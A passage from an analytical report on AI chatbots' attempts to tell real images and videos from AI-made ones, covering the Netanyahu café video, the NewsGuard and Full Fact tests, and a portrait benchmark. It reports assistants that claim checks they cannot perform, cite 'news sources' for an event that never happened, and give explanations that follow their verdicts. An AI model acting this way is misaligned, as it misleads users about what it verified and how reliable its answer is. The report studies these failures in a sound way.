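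GPT-5 made a similar mistake about the Reuters photograph from Gaza because it searched poorly. Grok's answer about the café video didn't account for how new the video was. Even a perfect search could have run before anyone had reported the visit. Suppose Grok has a 5% chance of finding a report of a real visit ten minutes after the video goes up and a 99% chance a day later, and that nobody reports a fake visit as real. If the video is initially as likely to be real as fake, finding nothing after ten minutes raises the probability of a fake only to 51%, while finding nothing after a day raises it to 99%.

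News coverage can also lead an assistant to mistake a fake for a real video or image. In June 2025 Grok said an AI-made clip of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real, relying on accurate reports of Iranian strikes from outlets such as CNN and CBS News. It later made the same mistake about the state dinner photograph.

Grok called it implausible that Netanyahu would discuss "classified" operations in a public café. News outlets quoted him in the clip talking about coffee, fingers and how well Israelis were behaving, none of which was classified. A leader who wants to end a rumour of his death also has good reason to be seen somewhere ordinary.

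In other replies Grok listed supposed signs of a fake, including coffee that stayed level, unnatural lip movements and "casual talk of ops", which is not a visual flaw. Users were making the same complaint about the coffee, so Grok may have picked it up from them. Chowdhury attributes the motionless coffee to heavy compression, and the WITNESS teams found no significant evidence of manipulation using lip-sync tools.

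### The wording and language of the question

The question under the café video, as shown by NewsX, was "Is the video real or AI-generated?" The user's wording favours neither answer, so it probably did not cause the error, and the caption is a better explanation.

Factnameh argues that the wording of the question matters in other cases, such as the missile clip that got different wrong answers in English and Arabic. According to Mahadevan, Grok guesses what an image shows partly from that wording, so asking in another language can change the guess.

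Factnameh connects this to an audit of five language models it did with a group called Gazzetta. Some models resisted the framing of a politically loaded question, while others mirrored it, adopting the question's vocabulary and causal assumptions. For instance, if someone asks a mirroring model why Israel faked a video, it may explain the motive without establishing that the video was fake.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for a language effect on pictures is weak. Factnameh gives examples of Grok's mistakes without counting how often each language produced each answer, and Grok's answers vary anyway. In the airport case, where 31% of the early replies confirmed the false claim, two replies picked at random would have disagreed about it 43% of the time. One English answer and one Arabic answer could easily differ because of this variation alone. A proper test would ask Grok the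 same question about the same clip many times in each language and check whether it was finding different posts in each. The audit supports the general idea of mirroring, but it dealt with political questions, so applying it to pictures is an inference.

### What a false alarm adds to the liar's dividend

Netanyahu wanted people to believe the recording, and his enemies gained from calling it fake. This differs from the usual example of the liar's dividend, in which a politician escapes a damaging recording by calling it fake. On 16 March Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article headed "New Video of Netanyahu Proves Fake", with a list of supposed flaws and a screenshot from an AI detector.

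Readers have an obvious reason to distrust Tasnim on this subject, but Grok belongs to an American company and has no apparent stake in whether Netanyahu is alive. Its verdict takes seconds to get, refers to the particular clip, and fits in a screenshot. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that people turn to these tools because they see them as "neutral arbiters". Grok's verdict on the café video wasn't neutral, because one of its main reasons was a hostile caption.

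Grok called the Huckabee video both fake and authentic within a day, so people on either side could quote the answer they preferred.

Netanyahu could at least respond to the deepfake claim with more videos, an ambassador and the attention of Reuters, which few people can do. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). According to Gregory, human rights groups now get conflict footage authenticated in advance because they expect someone to call it AI.

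IBTimes UK's *Is Benjamin Netanyahu Still Alive?* reports that screenshots of Grok's verdict spread quickly. Several news outlets put the verdict in their headlines. Another IBTimes UK article (2026) said that "AI analysis" had found the coffee static and the lip-syncing unnatural, which made a chatbot's reply sound like a laboratory result. The OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international register of AI incidents, listed the real café clip as a suspected deepfake, though it cited a content creator and unnamed "experts" rather than Grok.

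Whether Grok changed what people believed is much less certain. Chowdhury writes that it cemented the public's doubt, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495* cites reports that it amplified doubts, but neither gives a measurement. Millions of people had seen the six-finger claim before the café video existed, and many users found fault with the coffee on their own. View counts are also a poor guide to belief. One network ISD studied drew more than 43 million views for posts about Netanyahu's supposed death, but ISD concluded that such accounts aimed more to amuse than to convince. Some people may likewise have shared Grok's verdict because they found it funny, not because they believed it.

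## Fake videos passed as real: the NewsGuard and Full Fact tests

Grok's verdict on the Netanyahu café video was a false alarm. Two tests published in 2026 mostly found the opposite error, fake videos passed as real, but neither test had much chance of detecting false alarms.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims, ran the first test. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video tool, to make 20 videos, each presenting a false claim from the database as fact (Chomnalez and Marchl, *AI Fools Itself*, 2026). Sora put a watermark on every video, a small moving logo with its name. The analysts removed the watermark from one copy of each video with a free online tool, then uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each version, which made 40 prompts per assistant without the watermark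 and 40 with it.

| Assistant | Failed without the watermark | Failed with the watermark | Disclosed that it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% | 10% |

The assistants sometimes vouched for the events in fake videos as well as missing visual flaws. One video showed an agent of the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini both placed the scene at the Mexican border and said that "news sources" confirmed it or were consistent with it. The arrest never happened, so no news report could have confirmed it. The assistants may have matched the video to real coverage of other arrests, as Grok did when it matched the altered dinner photograph to a real dinner. All three assistants also vouched for a video of a Delta employee throwing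 a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat.

Grok evidently mistook the watermark on a video that still had its Sora watermark for a news channel's logo. The video claimed that Pakistan had given Iran ten Chinese-made fighter jets, and Grok replied that it "appears to be a news segment from Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. The video's format may have contributed to the mistake. When NewsGuard tested Sora on 20 false claims in the autumn of 2025, it got videos for 16 of them, and NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* describes most of these as news broadcasts with an anchor.

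In most of the watermarked tests, the assistants cited the logo as evidence that the video was AI-generated. They also seemed to search thoroughly for fact-checks of the video's claim mainly when the logo had made them suspicious. Such a search might often have found a debunking of the unmarked copies too, because NewsGuard had already catalogued all 20 claims as false.

### Answering without the ability to tell

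Asked about the results, OpenAI's Niko Felix acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot tell whether content is AI-generated, but did not explain why the chatbot so rarely tells users this. When NewsGuard asked about a video claiming that phones in Britain now come with a digital ID installed, ChatGPT answered that the video "does not appear to be AI-generated", which a user would naturally take to mean it had checked.

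Gemini did better with a video about an Italian bill on sexual consent. It answered that it could not run a detection scan on a video file. Google spokesman Elijah Lawal said the company had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. In a small side test, Gemini recognised all five Google-made images that NewsGuard gave it. xAI, which makes Grok, did not reply.

OpenAI has since built a separate checking tool. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) reported in May that anyone could upload an image to a public site, which looks for marks left by OpenAI's products. The site now also accepts audio and PDF files, but not video. Although OpenAI has discontinued Sora, the site can't check Sora clips already in circulation.

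### What the failure rates measure

NewsGuard counted a refusal as a failure because it does not tell the user that the video is AI-made. This is a fair way to score usefulness but a poor way to score honesty. If ChatGPT had followed Felix's description of its abilities and declined every time, it would have failed on all 40 prompts and finished behind Grok. Refusals were probably few, and most failures were probably wrong answers, because an assistant that declines would normally give a reason and the assistants rarely admitted to any limit. The published scoring also has no category for an answer that debunks the claim without saying how the video was made, though such an answer would serve most users well.

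More seriously, NewsGuard included no real videos. An assistant that called everything fake would have scored perfectly, but would also have called the Netanyahu video a deepfake. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate sensitivity or criterion. Grok caught 5% of the unmarked fakes, which is consistent with very different levels of sensitivity. If it also calls 5% of real videos fake, its d′ is zero and it cannot tell the two apart. If it calls only one real video in a thousand fake, its d′ is about 1.45, meaning it can distinguish them moderately well but leans very strongly towards "real".

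A test with both real and fake videos suggests that the errors come partly from difficulty telling the two apart and partly from a tendency to answer "real". For *VideoASMR-Bench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 real clips of the quiet tapping, cutting and brushing that some people find soothing, and made 2,235 fakes with nine video generators. On evenly mixed sets, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5 was right 55.8% of the time and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro 70.6%. Ten human judges averaged 87.5%. The models called up to about 71% of the fakes genuine, and their scores fell by about 30 points on average when watermarks were removed. The clips make no claim about the news, so the errors came from how the models processed the pictures and sound rather than from a bad search.

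Assistants do not always lean this way. In the *EviScene* test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools, rejected most of the true images. A failure rate from January 2026 also may not hold for a later model, and NewsGuard did not name the versions it tested. The Decoder presumed that they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The small number of prompts also makes the ranking uncertain. Grok and ChatGPT differed by a single answer. If the 40 answers were independent, Gemini's 31 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 62% to 88%. The actual uncertainty is greater because the answers came in pairs about the same 20 videos. But the watermark's effect is far too large to be chance. ChatGPT went from 37 failures to three when the only change was a visible watermark, so it was mostly reading the watermark and had little ability to recognise a fake video without it.

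That still matters to users, because removing the logo is free and takes no skill, so someone who wants to pass off a fake will remove it.

### Full Fact's log of errors

NewsGuard made its own fakes, while Full Fact used claims already circulating in Britain. From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about each claim they were checking. They put it to several models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. The models were Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

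The 39 errors are list entries, many of which cover more than one model. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six of those 33 concern text, such as a claim that Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales, and the other 27 concern pictures or video.

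In 14 of those 27 entries, at least one model treated an AI-made, edited or otherwise fake picture or video as real. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, all accepted a fake picture of the broken window through which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair flight. In two more, ChatGPT mistook fiction for real events, describing a video game clip as Israeli missile defence and a scene from an Egyptian television series as a real soldier knocked down by a blast. Ten entries involve genuine footage that the models matched to the wrong event. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok misidentified Spanish football fans as Albanians protesting against a land sale.

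Only one entry is purely a false alarm, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false, so the models saw few genuine pictures with honest captions, and the low count does not show that false alarms are rare. The mixture of errors shows how much a test made only of AI videos leaves out. Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, so most of its work concerns something else.

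Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so its log can't be used to calculate an error rate. If reporters put 50 claims to all five models, 60 wrong answers would be an error rate of 24%, but with 200 claims it would be 6%. Either rate would apply only to claims doubtful enough to attract a fact-checker, not to the pictures people see every day. Comparing the models is a little safer. If each got the same questions, Grok made serious errors more than twice as often as ChatGPT, however many questions there were.

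### Right because somebody has already checked

After Full Fact published, many of the answers improved. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right, and so did those that had mistaken a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for a victory celebration. Grok had described an AI image of burning ambulances as showing the real arson attack on a Jewish charity in Golders Green, in north London, but later called the image fake and cited Full Fact's article. Grok's answer about a fake picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, was also later correct, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the picture real.

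Five of the six errors made after publication were already among the 33 earlier entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro still said that the market fire was AI-generated, and Grok still accepted a fake human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. In the sixth error, which was new, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. If a model gets a picture wrong 30% of the time, at random, then asking again after a wrong answer will produce a right one 70% of the time, even if nobody has published anything. Other news coverage also accumulates as days pass. To measure the effect of its articles, Full Fact would have needed to ask each question several times in both rounds and delay publication for some claims as a comparison. The citations are better evidence of an effect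 than the improvement is, since they show that the models had found the articles and were using them.

An experiment with written claims supports the same conclusion. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers asked models to judge claims and gave them relevant summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checks. The best set-up reached a macro F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. (F1 combines the share of items with a given verdict that a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that verdict. Macro F1 averages this over the verdicts, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers concluded that the models were limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. That is true of this task, but journalists had already investigated the claims, so the models could read the answer in the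 summaries, which is much easier than finding it themselves.

This explains how an assistant can seem reliable to someone who tests it on last month's hoaxes and still fail on this morning's. A correction can spread quickly once it exists, as the Community Note about the fake airport video did, but the human work of finding the original, locating the scene or telephoning the person who posted it is slow. Full Fact first questioned the models when that work was nearly finished. Someone who asks an hour after a picture appears is likely to get a worse answer, at the time when people most want to know and a false picture may be spreading fastest.

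Claims that no fact-checker takes up are even harder for an assistant to check. If someone doctors a picture of a local councillor, for example, there may never be an article about it for the assistant to find.

### Whether the tests reached the real products

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had not tested what ordinary people use. Its reporters had reached the models through an API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Full Fact said it used the API because outsiders cannot tell which version is answering in an app, whereas the API let it choose a Gemini model by name.

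The objection is sound in general, because an app may add instructions, search tools, and memories of earlier conversations that a bare model lacks. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports the finding in its title and cites earlier work in which identical prompts got different answers from a bare model and from real users' sessions in ChatGPT or Gemini. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that companies often update models silently, so even a named model can change during a test. But neither point shows that the app would have done better on Full Fact's questions, since it could also have done worse.

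The objection also leaves outsiders with few good options. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health chatbots, argues that researchers have no way to recreate the consumer products on a large scale, and that regulators should make companies provide one. It warns that otherwise only the companies will be able to assess their products. Anyone can still test an app by hand, as NewsGuard seems to have done, but this keeps the samples small.

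OpenAI's second criticism was that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. A model that gets only a link may read the caption without seeing the picture, and some of the answers seem to fit this. Given an AI-made image of a rally against Reform UK in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale", which are hard to explain as descriptions of a picture the models had examined. Some of the errors may therefore be poor evidence of how well the models judge images, though they are still evidence of what happens when a user pastes in a link, if the app handles links in the same way. The criticism does not apply to NewsGuard, which uploaded the files and still found ChatGPT failing on 37 of 40 prompts.

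Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the developer channel "isn't representative of how most people use AI". Google is right about part of the log, since the two older 2.5 models gave 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers before publication. But the other seven came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to the newest generation Full Fact knew of and also made two of the six later errors.

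Google added that it had retested the same claims on the Gemini website after Full Fact got in touch, and that "they were consistently debunked". But Full Fact had already published its articles on the claims by then, so Gemini could have found them if it was able to search the web. Google's result is what we would expect if assistants depend on human fact-checks, and it doesn't show how the website would have answered before the articles existed. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment about Grok.

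### Later tests

Newer results are better, but they concern written claims. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Many of the questions may have been easier than a fresh photograph because journalists had already had time to report the facts. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June, weeks before the test (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

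Full Fact has also begun a more systematic test, which it calls a public interest benchmark. Its staff ask the same questions every day and score the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Using a fixed set of questions makes it possible to calculate how often the answers fail, which the earlier log did not allow, and repeating them shows how much the answers vary by chance. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full.

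The first report came out in October 2026, after ten weeks of questions. It covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and a few contradicted earlier answers.

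The 22 questions range from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They do not measure how well an assistant judges a new picture. To measure that, Full Fact would have to upload files to the consumer apps within hours of the files appearing, include genuine pictures among the fakes, and record every answer, right or wrong, before its own reporters published their answers.

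## The portrait benchmark: models that see better than people but lean towards one answer

In the August 2026 study *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Sunwhi Kim and three colleagues gave 19 models the face portraits that 1,667 adults had already judged. Unlike NewsGuard's test, the study used both real and AI-made pictures, so it shows how well models tell the two apart.

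A year earlier, assistants were poor at this. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants, through their websites, on 30 real photographs and 70 fakes. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, caught 53 of the fakes, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 30, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 16 and Grok 3 caught 8. Gemini did best on the real photographs, judging 27 of the 30 to be real, but largely because it called most pictures real. ChatGPT consistently mistook fakes in a vintage style, with sepia tones or film grain, for real photographs.

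### People and models on the same portraits

To make the AI portraits for *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) started with 70 photographs from a public collection of Flickr portraits. In July 2025 they had two image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, describe each photograph and then make a new portrait from the description. Each participant practised on four pictures with feedback and then judged 20 more, one at a time, of which ten were real photographs and five came from each generator. Participants were right 85% of the time on average, but the average was 88.5% for adults in their 20s and 65.9% for adults in their 60s.

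The models also got four labelled examples, then judged the remaining 198 pictures one by one. For each, they answered "REAL" or "AI" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence explanation. Kim and colleagues weighted the scores to match the mix of real and AI pictures the people had seen, so guessing would score 50%.

The best of the 14 models the researchers tested in June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 87.1%, statistically indistinguishable from people in their 20s and 30s. Four weeks later the researchers tested five new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly identified all 132 AI portraits. More expensive models did not always score higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.0%, almost 23 points below the company's cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

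| Judge | Score | Real photographs accepted | AI portraits caught | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.8% | 98.5% | 87.1% | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July) | 88.6% | 77.3% | 100% | −0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 87.1% | 95.5% | 78.8% | +0.42 |
| Adults of all ages | 85.2% | 85.7% | 84.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 64.0% | 31.8% | 96.2% | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (June) | 58.3% | 98.5% | 18.2% | +1.45 |

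The people worked under slightly worse conditions than the models. Four in five used a phone, nobody could zoom in, and the pictures appeared somewhat smaller than the files the models received. Kim and Kim found that people on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones, close to Sol's lead of 4.3 points over adults in their 20s. But accuracy fell with age much faster on phones than on computers, so using a phone probably lowered older people's scores most and explains little of Sol's lead over young adults.

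### Sensitivity and lean

Fable 5 was at least as good as Sol at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was 3.41, against 3.13 for Sol and about 2.3 for people in their 20s. It scored lower than Sol because it leaned heavily towards answering "AI", and it mislabelled 15 of the 66 real photographs. With the same sensitivity and no lean, it would have scored about 96%, if the bell-curve assumptions behind d′ hold.

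The models' criteria ran from −1.10 for Opus 4.8, which answered "AI" 87% of the time, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted nearly everything. People's criteria averaged close to zero in every age group. Older people were worse at telling the portraits apart, but did not become more suspicious or more trusting. (The study's full title adds that models have not overtaken people's "calibration". The authors mean this balance between the two answers, not the match between confidence and accuracy.)

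The comparison somewhat favours people, because each model is a single judge, while each human figure averages at least 79 people. An average near zero could hide suspicious and trusting people who cancel each other out. The difference still matters in practice, because opposite leans partly cancel in a crowd, while everyone who asks Fable 5 gets answers with the same lean.

### When most pictures are real

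Half the pictures in each person's session were fake. On that mix, Fable 5 and adults in their 20s score almost the same, but Fable 5 does worse when fakes are rare. Suppose 50 pictures out of 1,000 are fake. With the same error rates, Fable 5 would flag all 50 fakes and about 216 of the 950 real pictures, so only 19% of its flags would be right. Sol would flag about 44 fakes and 14 real pictures, so 75% of its flags would be right. A typical person in their 20s, who misjudges about 11.5% of both real and fake pictures, would flag 44 fakes and 109 real pictures, so 29% of their flags would be right.

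The figure for Sol is uncertain because it comes from a single mistake on 66 real photographs. Sol's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 8%, which means that between about 95% and 36% of its flags would be correct. The estimate for Fable 5 is firmer because it is based on 15 mistakes, and most of its flags would be wrong across the plausible range of its false-alarm rate.

Which lean does more harm depends on how the verdict is used. A bank that checks new customers' selfies may prefer Fable 5's lean. Asking 216 honest people for a second picture is a nuisance, but each of the six fakes that Sol let through might be used to open a fraudulent account. A newsroom that uses a model to choose which pictures a person should examine may also prefer Fable 5's lean, provided it has enough staff to look at 266 pictures.

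For a chatbot that answers the public, leaning towards "AI" is usually worse than leaning towards "real", because nobody checks its answers. Users are told that a real picture is fake, as happened with the Netanyahu video. Sol's lean towards "real" is safer here, but it still calls one fake in eight real, and a user may repeat that verdict as proof.

People probably ask chatbots mostly about pictures they already doubt, so more than 5% of those pictures may be fake. If half were fake, about 81% of Fable 5's flags would be right. More than half of its flags would be right as long as fakes made up more than about 19% of the pictures. The user doesn't know what share of the pictures are fake, and that share can change within a day when a false story spreads.

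### Repeated runs and stated confidence

Kim and colleagues ran every model five more times, with a different set of four labelled examples each time. Across all six runs, 25.7% of the verdicts changed at least once. Sol averaged 92.1% over the five extra runs but fell to 84.5% in one, below the score of people in their 20s. Fable 5 was the most stable model, changing 11.4% of its verdicts. It averaged 91.9% over the extra runs, so its 88.6% in the main test was unusually low.

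The four June models that the researchers examined more closely changed 7% to 14% of their answers, not a quarter, between the original run and one with new examples. Some of that was noise, since answers also changed when the researchers repeated the identical prompt two weeks later. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5%.

Ordinary users do not give a chatbot labelled examples, but they often send several pictures in one conversation, which might have a similar effect. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-made faces, reports that Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell by 17.1%, to below chance, when a real photograph appeared beside the generated one.

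Calibration improved between June and July. Most of the June models were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had an average confidence of 87.5 but scored 58.3%. In July, Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its score, and Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its score. Both also reported higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong, by 8.5 and 9.3 points respectively, while the difference for most June models was under two points.

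This is progress since the Tow Center's 2025 test, in which users could learn almost nothing from a confident tone. But a difference of 8.5 points is small. Sol's confidence must have averaged about 85 on the portraits it got wrong, which most users would take as a firm answer. Good calibration on an even mix of real and fake images also does not carry over to a mix with few fakes. Fable 5's average confidence was about 83, yet only 19% of its flags would be right in the example above.

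### Explanations that follow the verdict

The models' one-sentence explanations sounded like expert analysis. About half of them mentioned skin or surfaces that were too smooth. Judgments with this explanation were 24 points more accurate than other judgments on AI portraits, but 78 points less accurate than other judgments on real photographs. The pattern was reversed for explanations that called the picture natural or realistic. The explanations described faces as too smooth when the verdict was "AI" and as natural when it was "real", whether or not the verdict was correct.

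Some of this is unavoidable, because even an honest person who mistakes a real face for a fake will point to something that looks artificial. Comparing explanations for the same verdict is a better test of whether a reason adds information. Verdicts of "AI" that mentioned excessive smoothness were right 12 percentage points more often than those that did not, so that reason carried some information. Verdicts of "real" that called the picture natural were right only 3.5 points more often than those that did not, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so that reason may have added nothing.

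The order of the answers is another reason to doubt the explanations. The prompt required the verdict first, then the confidence, then the explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation could have influenced the verdict only if the model had already worked out that explanation in hidden reasoning. One model correctly called a portrait AI-made but attributed it to StyleGAN2, an older generator that had made none of the pictures.

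People were not very good at explaining their answers either. Of the nine visual cues on their checklist, only skin or fabric texture was associated with higher accuracy once the researchers controlled for age, sex and device. People who said they had looked at the eyes did slightly worse than others. But over 40% of people said they relied on a feeling, while the models' explanations almost never mentioned intuition or uncertainty.

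### Fakes in circulation

The portraits are an easy set in some ways, because each shows a single face and the generators date from July 2025. Sol caught 94% of the Imagen 3 portraits but only 80% of the ChatGPT-4o ones, and most other models also did worse on ChatGPT-4o, so a better generator could lower all the scores. Some models may also have trained on the test. The real photographs belong to a public collection, the experiment's website has served all the pictures since August 2025, and the public data release shows which are real. Fable 5's 15 false alarms suggest that it had not simply memorised the real photographs.

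*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them with false claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People checked the evidence for every label. Sol caught only 40.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11 of the 638 real photographs. These rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a criterion of about +1.2, so compared with the portraits, Sol was worse at telling real from fake and much more inclined to answer "real".

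The models also rank differently on the two tests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came twelfth of 19 on the portraits but beat Sol on the circulating images, with a balanced accuracy of 77% against 69%. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first on those images with 79%. The comparison is not exact, because Yu and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples and turned their reasoning off or down. But when Kim and colleagues set Sol's reasoning to the maximum, its portrait score rose by only 1.5 points, so reasoning alone probably does not explain the drop.

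The models caught some of the fakes by reading text in the post, such as a watermark. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. Sol caught 62% of these fakes in the posts and 34% in the crops. It rejected one train scene because of a visible Sora watermark, then accepted the same scene as plausible news footage after the watermark was cropped out. NewsGuard found that ChatGPT also depended on watermarks.

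### Edited photographs

An edited photograph is harder still to judge, because most of it is real. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that several dedicated detection programs did little better than chance when AI had filled in only part of a picture, although such programs often have high reported accuracy on fully generated images.

Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images. On 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems they tested accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a case in China in which somebody submitted a photograph as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. An AI edit had removed two parked vehicles, and none of the systems correctly told the two versions apart. The altered photograph of the state dinner was the same kind of edit. Twenty pairs are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

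Training helps, at least on familiar edits. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on sets with equal numbers of edited and authentic pictures. Before training, the model averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. The researchers then rewarded it for accepting authentic pictures and for drawing a box around the altered part of edited ones, and its average rose to 81%. It reached 95% on one set of edits but only 59% on manipulated faces, which suggests that skill at spotting wholly generated faces may not extend to altered ones. The researchers did not test Sol, Fable 5 or any other leading assistant, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

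The system scored 95% on that set, but the areas it marked overlapped the real edits by only 14% on average. It usually recognised that a picture had been edited without locating the edit precisely, so it may have been responding to something else in the picture.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, tested this possibility with a different small model. They used pictures from Nano-Banana, Google's image editor, which redraws the whole photograph even when the user asks for a small change. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random edited picture higher than a random authentic one, so guessing would give 50%. No existing detector or untrained open model they tried exceeded 58%. Their model reached 93% after training on Nano-Banana's edits.

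The researchers then tested the edit and the redrawing separately. In one version of each picture, they undid the edit by pasting the original pixels back over it, leaving the rest as Nano-Banana had redrawn it. In another, they pasted only the edited patch into the untouched photograph. The model detected the first version, which contained no edit, slightly better than the second (70% against 64%). It had mostly learned to recognise Nano-Banana's output. On edits by other tools, it scored 67% for Qwen-Image-Edit and did no better than chance for DALL-E 2.

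Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write its reasons before its verdict, which should make the reasons more useful because they can then affect the verdict. When the researchers gave the model the reasoning for another picture, its verdict followed that reasoning every time. But the model scored only 53%, because its first claim tended to determine the verdict, and that verdict was usually wrong when the picture was an edit.

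### Video

The models do much worse on video. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and had nine generators continue the scene from the first frame of each. GPT-5.5, which had caught 79% of the AI portraits, caught between 2.9% and 4.4% of the fake clips, depending on the prompt, and accepted more than 99% of the real ones. When the researchers asked for a numerical rating, GPT-5.5 tended to rate the fakes as more suspicious than the real clips (an AUC of 62%, where 50% is chance), a difference that barely showed in its yes-or-no answers.

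Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. It caught just over half of the fakes and accepted nearly three-quarters of the real clips, so it leaned slightly towards "real". It had leaned strongly the other way on the *EviScene* images. That test asked instead whether the evidence supported what the image showed, but the reversal still means that users cannot learn which way a model leans and assume it will always lean that way. Changing only the wording of the prompt can also reverse a model's lean. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, caught 85% of the fake clips when Liang and colleagues asked for a simple verdict, but 5.5% when they also asked it to score several aspects of the clip.

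People also lean towards answering "real" when they judge video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips of a single person speaking in public. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the AI-made ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8 and a criterion of about +0.3. People's balanced answers on the portraits may therefore have depended on the task. Someone who leans towards "real" gains little from asking a model that leans further the same way. On clips like those of Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 would call more than 95 of every 100 fakes real.

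## The White House arrest photograph: a watermark detector inside a chatbot

Models that judge a picture by its appearance do badly on edited photographs. A watermark check instead looks for a hidden signal that the editing tool left in the file. Google offers such a check inside Gemini, and on 22 January 2026 journalists used it on a picture the White House had posted. Gemini gave them three answers that day, and the first contradicted the other two.

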